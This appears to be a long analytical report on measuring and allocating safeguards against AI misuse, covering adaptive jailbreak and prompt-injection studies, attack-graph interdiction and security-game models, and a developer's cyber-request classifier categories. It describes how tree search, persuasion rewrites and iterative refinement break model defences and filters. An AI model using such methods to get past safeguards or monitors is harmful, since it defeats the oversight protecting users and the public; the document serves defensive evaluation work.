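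Red-team lists often omit dual-use requests. Mazeika and colleagues removed or altered requests that many people might make for good reasons, such as writing an encryption function, which both security software and ransomware use, because developers would be unlikely to block them. Removing these requests makes the score easier to interpret, since the safeguards should have blocked nearly every request that succeeds. But an attacker may need that kind of help at some step, and the list gives developers no guidance on whether to restrict it.

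### When the attacker changes the wording

A fixed list tests whether safeguards stop prompts that someone wrote earlier, usually against other systems. An adaptive attacker writes new prompts for the system he is attacking. The static-adaptive gap is the difference between the success rates of the fixed list and the adaptive attacker.

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The defences were of four kinds: added instructions to the model, training on known attacks, filters that screen inputs or outputs, and checks whose details the attacker is assumed not to know. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with automated methods that propose a prompt, score the system's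 response and use the score to improve the next prompt. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

The automated attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences. One defence that relied on training had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on a fixed benchmark, and adaptive search raised it to 96 per cent. For two defences that relied on added instructions, the rate rose from as low as 1 per cent to above 95 per cent. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90 per cent of the time, and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time. One defence with a hidden check let through 76 per cent of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95 per cent when the attacker knew how it worked.

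On one subset of the tests, human participants succeeded in 100 per cent of cases and automated search in 69 per cent. The human figure combines the results of all participants, so a single attacker would probably do worse. But the gap means that a developer cannot treat a failed automated search as proof that no attack exists.

Most of these tests concerned prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while working for an honest user. In misuse, the user is the attacker. But two of the defences were aimed at jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks using HarmBench requests succeeded against them 98 and 100 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They accept that filters still stop some unsophisticated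 attackers, so a filter that fails this test may be worth having for a developer whose main worry is novices.

The gap also appears when the harmful requests come from the same list. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) sent HarmBench requests to an agent running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash, with and without Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3. The classifier cut the success rate of plain requests from 25.9 to 2.8 per cent, and of attack prompts prepared in advance from 25.6 to 8.2 per cent. Against two automated attackers that revised their prompts after each answer, it cut the success rate only from 50 to 39.9 per cent and from 98 to 97.9 per cent. A test using only plain requests would make the classifier seem to remove nine tenths of the problem, although it removes only one fifth against the weaker adaptive attacker.

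### Opus 4.8 and two versions of Fable

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin tested whether the gap persists in heavily trained commercial models. The first version, from June 2026, covered Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and an open-weight model without safety training served as the attacker. Five models from different companies graded every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four judged the answer harmful.

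He used four types of attack. Fixed templates disguise a request by encoding it, splitting it or placing it in a standard frame. In iterative refinement, the attacker rewrites a prompt after each refusal. Tree search tries several rewritings at once and develops the most promising. Persuasion rewrites the request once to include a plausible reason for asking, without using feedback from the target.

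| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Iterative refinement (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, non-empty replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, non-empty replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

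For Opus 4.8, tree search appears to be 50 times as successful as fixed templates, partly because of how Franco counts attempts. He counted the six templates applied to each request as six attempts, but a whole tree search on one request as one. The templates produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, so they succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1 per cent. Tree search succeeded on 667. Measured by request, tree search was therefore at least eight times as successful as the templates against Opus 4.8, and at least 23 times as successful against Fable 5.

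Feedback from the target does not explain the whole difference. Persuasion uses no feedback, yet against Fable 5.1 it came within about a percentage point of tree search. Evidently, an attack that writes a new justification for each request can succeed where a standard disguise fails. Fixed templates are still useful for testing other models. Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks were among the most effective against eight open-weight models.

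Robustness did not improve steadily from one release to the next. The combined success rate of tree search and persuasion fell from 5.76 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 2.72 per cent for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19 per cent for Fable 5.1. Some categories improved between the two Fable versions. For example, the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent. Franco reads this as a sign that targeted repairs work, though it is impossible to tell from the scores alone what Anthropic changed. A developer should still rerun the whole list after a repair, since the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.42 to 7.63 per cent in the same release.

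Franco acknowledges that the comparison between the Fable versions is flawed because he used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. Part of the increase may come from a better attacker. He argues that a better attacker would not have made child-safety requests harder to break, and that its effect should have been similar for tree search and persuasion. The direction of the change is therefore more reliable than its size. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but he has not done so.

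The last two rows of the table separate robustness from the tendency to return nothing. The overall success rate is the share of attempts that draw a reply, multiplied by the share of those replies that are harmful. For Fable 5 under tree search, this is roughly

0.52 × 9.74% = 5.0%,

and for Opus 4.8 it is 0.84 × 10.13% = 8.5%. Once the models replied, tree search broke them at almost the same rate, so most of Fable 5's advantage came from giving no reply to nearly half of the attempts. Under persuasion, the three models still differed widely among the attempts they replied to. The correction is incomplete, because a written refusal also counts as a reply.

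An empty reply gives an attacker nothing, but a system that rejects anything resembling an attack may also reject honest users. A list of only harmful requests cannot reveal this. Three of the models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. These models may have recognised the form of the attack and refused regardless of its content. To distinguish such refusals from real robustness, the developer also has to send harmless requests and count how many are refused.

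The grading rule matters almost as much as the attack. If Franco had counted an answer as harmful whenever one of the five graders said so, the rate for Opus 4.8 on tree search and persuasion would have been 10.39 per cent. If he had required all five to agree, it would have been 1.37 per cent. Fable 5 ranks as the most robust under every rule, but Opus 4.8 scores worse than Fable 5.1 under the two most lenient rules and better under the rest. Franco has not had people check the grades on a large scale. He also tested the models without a finished product's output filters and monitoring, which would lower the rates.

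FAR.AI, a research organisation, reached a more favourable result for Opus 4.8 on a different measure. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and defines these as techniques that succeed more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one area of misuse. The two results are compatible, since an attacker who can break one request in twelve, each with its own prompt, does not have a technique that works on most of them. Such successes are less useful than a universal jailbreak for an attack with several steps.

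### The same gap in agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, such as email or a web browser. Prompt injection is a particular danger for agents because they can take in an attacker's instructions from the data they read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. With a Llama model, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

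These averages overstate the effect of adaptation to an unknown degree. He and colleagues measured fixed attacks on 420 cases, but running every adaptive attack on all of them would have cost too much, so they measured adaptive attacks on only 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable. Some of the increase may come from these cases being easier. Their explanation of the gap is more useful for building a list. The defences they studied judge whether text looks or behaves like a known attack, and an attacker can change the text's appearance while keeping its purpose.

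### Refreshed and generated lists

If fixed prompts are the problem, a developer can replace them regularly or have a model generate new ones. Mazeika and colleagues tried this in training in 2024. They kept a pool of 180 attack prompts, used an automated attack to improve them against the model as it learned, and regularly replaced a fifth of the pool. Attacks of the kind used in training succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with strong conventional safety training. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently.

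He and colleagues found a related weakness in generated attacks. An attacker model rewarded only for success tends to repeat one successful trick, so a thousand new prompts may add very little variety. They added a reward for strategies that earlier attacks had not covered, and trained a defence on the resulting attacks. The defence also checks each action against the user's original task. It kept the success rate of all six types of adaptive attack below 10 per cent, with averages of 2.92 and 3.75 per cent on the two models.

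Le and colleagues update the defence during use instead of retraining the model. When a grader finds that an attack has succeeded, their system writes a general rule about the failure and supplies it to the model when a similar request arrives. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, this reduced the success rates of the two adaptive attackers from 50 to 7.8 per cent and from 98 to 17.8 per cent. On two other models, the final rates were between 7 and 11 per cent. An attack must succeed before the system can write a rule about it, unless the developer supplies rules in advance. The attackers were also general-purpose and had a limited number of tries. Nasr and colleagues would want the defence tested against an attacker designed to defeat it, perhaps by exploiting how it stores and retrieves rules.

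Refreshing the list answers much of the objection about wording, provided the new attacks are varied and adapted to the current system. Human knowledge still greatly affects what a search finds. In the tests for the *AI Security Leaderboard*, expert-guided search found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on the two models that had any.

However, refreshing the list makes it harder to compare versions of the system. When the score changes, the developer cannot tell whether the system or the list is responsible. Franco had the same problem after changing his attacker. A developer can avoid this by keeping one set of prompts fixed to catch regressions and using a second, changing set to look for new weaknesses.

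Rewording the requests also does not fix the list's other omissions. A step that none of the 510 requests covers remains untested even if a generator rewrites them in thousands of ways. A generator can also produce new requests, and Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed lists did. Adding requests still does not show which steps an attacker needs or how much an answer helps them. To get a success rate for each step, the developer has to label the requests with the steps of a pathway map before running the test.

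## Choosing which steps to block on a fixed budget

Once a developer has labelled its test requests by step, it can estimate the attacker's chance of success at each step and treat the choice of blocks as an optimisation problem. Every block has drawbacks, such as using staff time or computing power or refusing customers, and the developer has a fixed budget for these. It looks for the set of blocks within that budget that makes the attacker's best remaining route least likely to succeed.

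*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in company networks. Many large companies manage their accounts and permissions with Active Directory, a Microsoft product. An intruder who controls one account can often use its permissions to take over another, and eventually reach the top administrator's account. Guo and colleagues represent this as a graph in which each arrow is one such step and has a failure rate. The attacker picks the path with the highest chance of success, and the defender can block a limited number of arrows, such as eight in an eight-hour day if each takes an administrator an hour.

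The same approach fits a misuse pathway. Let p be the attacker's chance at a step without a block, q his lower chance with one, and S the set of steps that the developer blocks. The problem is to find

min over S of max over routes of (product of p for the route's open steps × product of q for its blocked steps),

where the total cost of the blocks in S must stay within the budget. The maximum represents the attacker, who takes the best route left to him, and the minimum represents the developer. Guo and colleagues set q to zero, because a revoked permission is useless to an intruder. Safeguards on an AI system sometimes fail, and the attacker can fall back on his own ability, so here q is above zero.

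### A worked example

An invented map has six steps. Blocking any step cuts the attacker's chance of success at that step to a tenth, but also stops some legitimate requests.

| Step | Attacker's chance | Legitimate requests a block would stop per day |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 5,000 |
| b | 0.5 | 100 |
| c | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| d | 0.4 | 150 |
| e | 0.3 | 50 |
| f | 0.4 | 400 |

Three routes lead to the harm:

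a-b-c: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20; a-d-c: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16; e-f: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Without any blocks, the attacker takes a-b-c. If the developer blocks b, the attacker replaces it with d, and his chance of success falls only from 0.20 to 0.16.

Suppose the developer has enough staff to build two safeguards. One team works from a red-team list and blocks b and d, the two requests that look worst. A second team works from the map and blocks c, which is on two of the routes, and e, which is on the remaining one.

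| Blocked steps | a-b-c | a-d-c | e-f | Best remaining route | Legitimate requests stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| b | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 100 |
| b and d | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 250 |
| c and e | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 2,050 |
| b, d and e | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 300 |

Each team built two safeguards, all equally strong, but the attacker is six times as likely to succeed against the team that worked from a list. This is because his best route no longer includes either step that team blocked.

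The answer changes if the budget is measured in refused customers. Blocking b, d and e leaves the attacker the same 0.02 chance of success as blocking c and e, but stops 300 legitimate requests a day instead of 2,050. The list-led team therefore needed only one more block, which would refuse few customers, to reach the best allocation. A team that scored each block separately would easily miss e, because blocking it alone achieves nothing when the attacker is using a-b-c. Once b and d are blocked, adding e cuts the attacker's chance from 0.12 to 0.02.

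These results depend on how complete the map is. If it lacks a fourth route that shares no steps with the others and has a 0.10 chance of success, the path-led choice leaves the attacker a chance of 0.10 and the list-led choice 0.12, so most of the path-led choice's advantage is gone. If the missing route instead runs through a and c, with an unknown step of 0.25 in place of b or d, its chance is again 0.10. Blocking c and e still leaves only 0.02, while blocking b, d and e leaves 0.10. Blocking c and e would therefore give the developer some protection against gaps in its map, but would turn away 1,750 more legitimate requests a day.

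The numbers are made up, so the example shows a mechanism and is not evidence that teams with lists choose worse blocks in practice. A team using a list could have picked c and e by luck or good judgement. Real estimates for each step are also much less certain, as the work on mapping routes showed.

Network security offers some support for the mechanism. Defenders traditionally rank weaknesses by individual severity scores. In *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, Ngo (2026) objects that such scores ignore how weaknesses combine along a path, and reports that methods which optimise over the whole attack graph disrupt attack paths better. But a company can extract this graph by scanning its own network with software, whereas a map of AI misuse pathways depends on human judgement. The advantage of working from a graph may well be smaller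 when the graph is less accurate.

### Minimum cuts and network interdiction

A cut is a set of steps that includes at least one from every route, and the minimum cut is the one that takes the least budget to block. In the example, it consists of b, d and e. Standard algorithms find minimum cuts quickly even on large graphs, so a developer with enough budget to cover every route can easily work out which steps to block.

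Some steps may be impossible to block because legitimate users depend on them. Guo and colleagues exclude these from the start. Ngo points out that a defender often discovers them only after the software has recommended a block, and proposes methods for asking the administrator about candidate paths or permissions, using each answer to plan the next question. Exempting one step can greatly increase the number of legitimate requests stopped. If the developer in the example decides that customers need b, the cut that stops the fewest legitimate requests becomes c and e, and the number stopped rises from 300 to 2,050 a day.

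The calculation becomes harder when the budget is too small for a cut, because the developer then has to decide which routes to leave open. With a limit of 250 legitimate requests a day, it can block any two of b, d and e. Blocking b and d leaves 0.12, b and e 0.16, and d and e 0.20. If the limit were 50 requests higher, it could block all three and reduce the figure to 0.02. A small increase in the budget can therefore matter far more than the previous one, so a developer should check how close it is to completing a cut before settling on a limit.

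Accurate estimates also matter more when some routes stay open. With a single block, the best choice in the example is a or c, which leaves a chance of 0.12. If the true chance at f were 0.8 instead of the estimated 0.4, route e-f would have a chance of 0.24, and the best single block would be e or f. The same error hardly affects a full cut, since blocking b, d and e would leave a chance of 0.024 instead of 0.02.

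Network interdiction is the general problem of changing a network, within a budget, so that an opponent has the greatest difficulty in crossing it. A logarithm turns the allocation problem into a familiar version of this. If the length of a step is minus the natural logarithm of its chance, the lengths along a route add up, and a-b-c has a length of

0.223 + 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.609.

The attacker's best route is the shortest one, which a computer can find with the methods navigation software uses for roads. A block that cuts a step's chance of success to a tenth of what it was adds 2.303 to that step's length. The developer has to choose which steps to lengthen to make the shortest route as long as possible.

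Finding the shortest route is easy, but choosing which steps to block is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 steps out of 100, and the value of blocking each step depends on which others the developer blocks. Guo and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even if every attack path is short. However, real networks resemble trees because companies tend to arrange accounts by department. Using methods designed for this shape, Guo and colleagues solved the problem on artificial networks with tens of thousands of nodes.

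An AI developer is unlikely to need such methods. If a map has 20 steps that the developer could block, there are about a million possible sets of steps to block, and an ordinary computer can check them all. Uncertain estimates and routes missing from the map are bigger obstacles than the computation.

### Committing before the attacker responds

The formula assumes that the developer moves first and the attacker chooses a route after seeing the blocks, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. This assumption suits AI safeguards fairly well, because an attacker can find out what a public system refuses by trying it. It is also cautious, because an attacker who knows less can do no better.

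A defender who moves first may gain by being unpredictable. Say that two routes share no steps, that each has a chance of 0.4, and that the defender can completely block one of them. If it always blocks the same route, the attacker takes the other and succeeds with a chance of 0.4. If it picks a route at random each time, and the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome, either route gives him

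0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Guo and colleagues solve the problem for both fixed and random blocking. Random blocking is a weak defense for a chatbot, though, because an attacker who is blocked can send the request again. It is more useful where the attacker loses something by failing, such as when a developer randomly selects accounts for review and bans those it catches.

### Several attackers, with limited foresight

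Real attackers often know less and plan less carefully than a Stackelberg game assumes. *Interdicting attack plans with boundedly-rational players and multiple attackers* (DuBois, Peper and Albert, 2023) models a defender who faces several attackers with different degrees of foresight. The attackers cannot see the defender's choices and have to guess them.

A level 0 attacker ignores defences and takes the easiest next step from wherever he is. A level 1 defender plans against that attacker, a level 2 attacker anticipates that defender and looks for a way round, and so on. Defenders plan against a mixture of all attackers below their own level. Experiments suggest that most people do not think beyond level 2 or 3.

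DuBois and colleagues illustrate this with two routes to stealing a server. The chance of success is 0.09 on the left route and 0.102 on the right, and the defender can afford one of three security measures. Attackers who ignore defences go right, so the defender should choose the measure that best protects that route. Slightly more strategic attackers expect this and go left, where a different measure works best. If three quarters of the attackers go right and the rest go left, the third measure is best. The best choice changes only because the attackers differ, since the routes, chances and costs are the same in all three cases.

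The objective changes accordingly. Instead of the chance on the attacker's best route, the defender minimises an average:

sum over attackers of (share of attempts × chance of success on the route that attacker takes).

This could suit a developer who sees many novices and a few experts. But the average counts every successful attack equally, so many petty fraudsters could outweigh one group capable of causing a disaster. A developer concerned with severe harm would also have to weight each attacker by the damage they could do.

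In a larger case study, the defender chose 4 of 10 measures for a randomly generated network. Level 1 and level 10 defenders agreed on only two of their four measures. No measure was chosen by every defender, but all of them left out the same four. A developer unsure about its attackers could use this kind of result to rule out measures that are a poor choice under every assumption, even if it cannot settle on a best set.

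DuBois and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender misjudges the attackers. Averaged over 100 random networks, underestimating the attackers' foresight was slightly worse than overestimating it. This gives some reason to plan for capable attackers when in doubt, though the effect did not hold everywhere. In the case study, the most strategic attackers did best against defenders at levels 7 and 8, because they found routes that those defenders had left weak. All of these networks were artificial, so the results describe the model's behavior, not how often real attackers look ahead.

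The attackers' ignorance simplifies the defender's calculation. When each attacker's route is fixed, a new block on it removes less risk if other blocks are already there. DuBois and colleagues use these diminishing returns to justify a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the block that prevents the most attacks per unit of cost. A version that also checks the best single block always achieves at least 39 per cent of the best possible result. In 40 random cases, it found the best set in 28 and came within 1.7 per cent of the best result in the rest.

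Blocks no longer have diminishing returns when the attacker responds to them. In the six-step example, blocking d alone achieves nothing, but blocking it after b removes another 0.04. The guarantee therefore does not hold for a developer whose attackers learn what it has blocked. Such a developer should compare whole sets of blocks, which is easy on a small map.

### Planning against a greedy attacker

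Using a greedy algorithm for the defender is very different from assuming that the attacker is greedy. A greedy attacker takes the step that looks most promising now, without considering later steps. This model of the attacker is tempting because it is easy to simulate and seems realistic for someone improvising.

In the six-step example, a greedy attacker starts with a, because his chance there is 0.8, compared with 0.3 at e. If the developer has blocked b and d, the best he can then achieve is

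0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02.

A developer who plans against an attacker who never tries e will block only b and d. An attacker who looks one step further ahead will take e-f and succeed with a chance of 0.12, six times what the developer expected.

Ling, Černý and colleagues (2026), in *Security Games with Layered Defenses*, prove that there is no limit to how badly this can go. In their model, several routes lead to a target, each protected by a series of controls such as firewalls and password checks. The attacker can switch routes at any time. He can also retry a control, but his chance of success usually falls with each failure until the control locks him out. Because delays also inconvenience legitimate users, the defender has a fixed total delay to distribute among the controls. A success after time t is worth e^(−λt) to the attacker, where λ is the rate at which success loses value.

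An attacker's ability to switch routes matters even in a simple case. Suppose one route succeeds with probability 0.8 on the first try and 0.6 on the second, and another succeeds with probability 0.7. The attacker should try the first route once and, if he fails, switch to the other, because 0.7 is higher than 0.6. A model in which he commits to one route in advance leaves out this switch.

There are quickly too many possible sequences of successes and failures to consider them all. In Ling and colleagues' tests with 100 routes, there would be roughly 15^100 situations to examine. They avoid this with the Gittins index, which scores each route by the reward the attacker can expect from pursuing it, relative to the time this takes. A route's score depends only on its own controls and past failures, and the attacker's best policy is always to work on the route with the highest score. A computer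 can therefore calculate the attacker's best response and gradually adjust the delays until no change helps the defender. This is easier than choosing steps to block outright, because the defender can make small changes to each delay and cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Ling and colleagues then compared two defenders on randomly generated networks, one who had planned for an optimal attacker and one who had planned for a greedy attacker. With five routes and λ = 2, the defender who had planned for a greedy attacker expected the attacker to gain 0.15 on average. An optimal attacker gained 0.51 against that defence, compared with 0.27 against the defence planned for an optimal attacker. These figures are discounted rewards, so they reflect both whether the attack succeeded and how long it took.

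Across the 15 settings in the main table, planning for a greedy attacker let an optimal one gain between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much as the best defence would have allowed. The defender's estimate was even further off, since it expected a greedy attacker to gain only 23 to 69 per cent of what an optimal one got. For a developer, this underestimate may be the more dangerous error, because it could lead them to release a system that only seems well protected.

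The simple model is good enough in one case, when each route has a single control and retries become less promising, because an attacker who always picks the highest immediate chance of success is then already playing optimally. The model is wrong when routes have several layers of controls, as serious misuse pathways do.

The true loss from assuming greedy attackers is probably smaller than these figures, because an optimal attacker knows every control and every probability, and no real attacker does. A more important limitation is the assumption that failure makes the next attempt harder. This fits password checks, but an attacker who rewrites prompts can learn from refusals, so his chance of success may rise with each attempt. Ling and colleagues show that the best policy can then reverse. If each route has one control and retries become more promising, the attacker should stay on the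 same route. The model cannot show how real attackers learn and retry, so this needs to be tested.

### Routes that share steps

The routes in Ling and colleagues' method have no steps in common, but a-b-c and a-d-c in the example share a and c. This matters because an attacker who switches routes does not have to repeat a shared step he has already completed. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends the method to routes that divide and rejoin.

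They show this with an attacker who can choose between a slow but certain attack and an opening step that leads to 20 quick alternatives, each with a one in ten chance of success. If an analyst draws 20 separate routes and repeats the opening step in each, every route looks slow and unlikely to succeed, so the certain attack seems best, with a value of 0.0821. But the attacker has to complete the opening step only once and can then try all 20 alternatives, so his best policy is worth 0.1769, more than twice as much. An analyst who lists routes separately can therefore seriously underestimate the importance of the step where they divide.

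The same effect appears in the six-step example if the attacker can try every step once and switch after a failure. Having completed a, he can try b and then d, and gets past at least one of them with a chance of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. Together with c, this gives 0.8 × 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.28. Adding the separate route e-f raises his overall chance to

1 − (1 − 0.28) × (1 − 0.12) = 0.37,

compared with 0.20 for the best single route. The path-led choices still do much better than the list-led one. Blocking b and d leaves 0.15, blocking b, d and e leaves 0.047, and blocking c and e leaves 0.040. But the last two are no longer equal, because an attacker who can try both b and d gets more out of two weak blocks than out of a single block at c.

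Tan and colleagues offer a second reading of the delays that suits AI misuse better. A control's length can represent not time but the rate at which each attempt exposes the attacker to detection, with detection ending the whole attack. A developer could then use the model to decide where to concentrate monitoring. This reading still fits AI misuse imperfectly, because a banned user who returns can continue with what he has already learned.

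Their method does not cover attacks in which several tasks must all succeed but can happen in any order. For example, someone might need both technical knowledge and materials, and could look for either first. Tan and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best policy is NP-hard when a graph combines such tasks with alternative routes. Many misuse pathways probably have this structure. The developer can still compute the attacker's best single route, as in the basic allocation problem, but would miss what the attacker gains by switching routes.

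### A proposal to use security games for AI oversight

All of these models come from network security. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (February 2026), Kim, Choo and colleagues proposed applying a related family, Stackelberg security games, to the oversight of AI. In such a game, a defender has too few resources to protect every target and commits to an often random pattern of protection. The attacker studies the pattern and chooses a target. For each target, each side has one payoff if the target is protected and another if it is not. Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used these games to plan patrols, and Kim and colleagues cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government.

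A small invented case shows how the calculation works. A developer has enough reviewers to examine one area of use each week. Undetected misuse would cause 10 units of harm in medicine and 4 in coding, and a review always prevents it. If the reviewers always examine medicine, the attacker turns to coding and causes 4 units of harm. If they examine medicine with a chance of 5/7 and coding with a chance of 2/7, the expected harm is the same wherever he goes:

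10 × 2/7 = 4 × 5/7 = 2.9.

Any other split would leave one of the areas more attractive to him.

Kim and colleagues suggest three uses for the game. A developer could decide which human feedback to check for sabotage before training a model on it. Before release, it could divide reviewers among areas such as medicine, law and coding. After release, it could assign its more reliable models to the tasks where failure or attack would do the most harm. Dividing reviewers is closest to choosing which steps to block, because the game would determine where they red-team for weaknesses.

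The paper is a proposal without experiments, and it lists many obstacles. The payoffs are unknown and may shift as models and attackers change. A general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, unlike an airport with its fixed number of terminals. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and there is no agreed way to represent them together as defensive resources. Records of jailbreaks and red-team exercises provide only limited data for predicting what attackers will do. The games also assume a very strong attacker, and their guarantees against a more realistic one are unclear.

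The most serious obstacle to using security games for misuse pathways is that these games usually treat targets as independent. The payoff depends only on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender protects it. In a pathway, the value of blocking one step depends on which others the developer has blocked, as with step e in the six-step example. Kim and colleagues recognise that tasks with several parts are hard to represent as targets. A developer could treat each complete route as a target, but a single block may then protect several targets at once, so the developer faces the interdiction problem again.

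Kim and colleagues call for testbeds that reproduce the dynamics of real AI systems. A useful test would compare a security game with a simple rule, such as dividing review time in proportion to possible harm. For medicine and coding, the rule gives medicine 10/14, or 5/7, of the time, the same share as the game. The test would therefore need harder cases, in which the two methods give different answers.

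## Setting the line on steps that legitimate users also need

In the allocation models from network security, a defender can only block a step or leave it open. An AI developer has more choices at a dual-use step. It can refuse everyone, help everyone, help only verified users, pass the request to a weaker model, or help everyone and watch for misuse.

A hypothetical step illustrates the downsides of each choice. Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 chance of succeeding at the step without help, 0.5 with the developer's previous model and 0.8 with its newest one. The newest model also receives 1,000 legitimate requests a day for the same task, 200 of them from users who are willing and able to prove who they are.

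| Choice | Attacker's chance | Legitimate requests refused per day | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0.3 | 1,000 | Customers leave for other tools |
| Help everyone | 0.8 | 0 | None |
| Help verified users | 0.3, or 0.8 if he passes the check | 800 | Delay, paperwork and personal data |
| Pass to the previous model | 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 weaker answers |
| Help everyone and monitor | 0.8 until the developer catches him | 0 | Stored conversations and staff to review them |

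The figure of 0.3 for refusing everyone holds only if the attacker can't get help elsewhere. If the previous model is still on sale and answers such requests, he can use it himself, and a refusal leaves him with 0.5. Passing all such requests to that model then gives him nothing new and spares 1,000 legitimate users a refusal.

The developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before it acts. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm that a block would prevent if it is, and C the cost of blocking it if it is not. Blocking is worthwhile when

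p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H).

If H is 99 times C, the threshold is 1 per cent, so the developer should block a request that has a 2 per cent chance of coming from an attacker. If the attacker can get the same help elsewhere, H is zero and no request is worth blocking, however suspicious it looks.

Passing requests to a weaker model changes both quantities. In the example, it lowers the attacker's chance by 0.3 instead of 0.5, so H falls from 99 to 59.4. If a weaker answer costs a legitimate user only a tenth as much as a refusal, C falls from 1 to 0.1, and the threshold becomes

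0.1 / (0.1 + 59.4) = 0.17 per cent.

With a fallback model, the developer can now justify intervening when only one such request in 600 is harmful, but many more people then get a worse answer than they paid for.

### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

Anthropic combined these choices when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model with the same weights. It first gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that pass cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because the classifiers catch most cyber work, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits (code that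 takes advantage of a flaw).

Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reason | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, evading detection, removing stolen data | Attackers gain far more than defenders, and the potential harm is high | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, lateral movement | Professionals do this work daily, and only their identity and authority distinguish them from attackers | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
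| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | The work helps defence more than offence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | The work improves security with little chance of abuse | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

How much defenders use a technique is only one factor in where the boundaries fall. Anthropic prohibits help with evading detection and removing data because both can do great harm and are common in real attacks, though it acknowledges that defenders regularly practise them. Studying malware counts as benign, although it involves dangerous code.

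In the four-stage network intrusion, gathering information from public sources is low-risk dual use, gaining entry and moving through the network are high-risk dual use, and taking the data out is prohibited use. Anthropic is thus most permissive at the first stage, where an attacker has many other tools, and aims to block the other three. However, these classifiers leave a gap at the second stage because they don't cover deceiving an employee without malware or any other cyber context. Anthropic covers some such topics with separate classifiers and does not consider others harmful.

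### The safety margin and the uplift rule

Fable 5 blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, and these blocks make up much of its safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that this margin is much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches. Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

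The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker whose jailbreak moves the boundary only slightly reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway, and has to move it further to reach the harmful ones. Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor cases of this kind. This protection depends on the classifier ranking requests roughly in order of danger. A wider margin does not help if the classifier mistakes a dangerous request for a clearly safe one.

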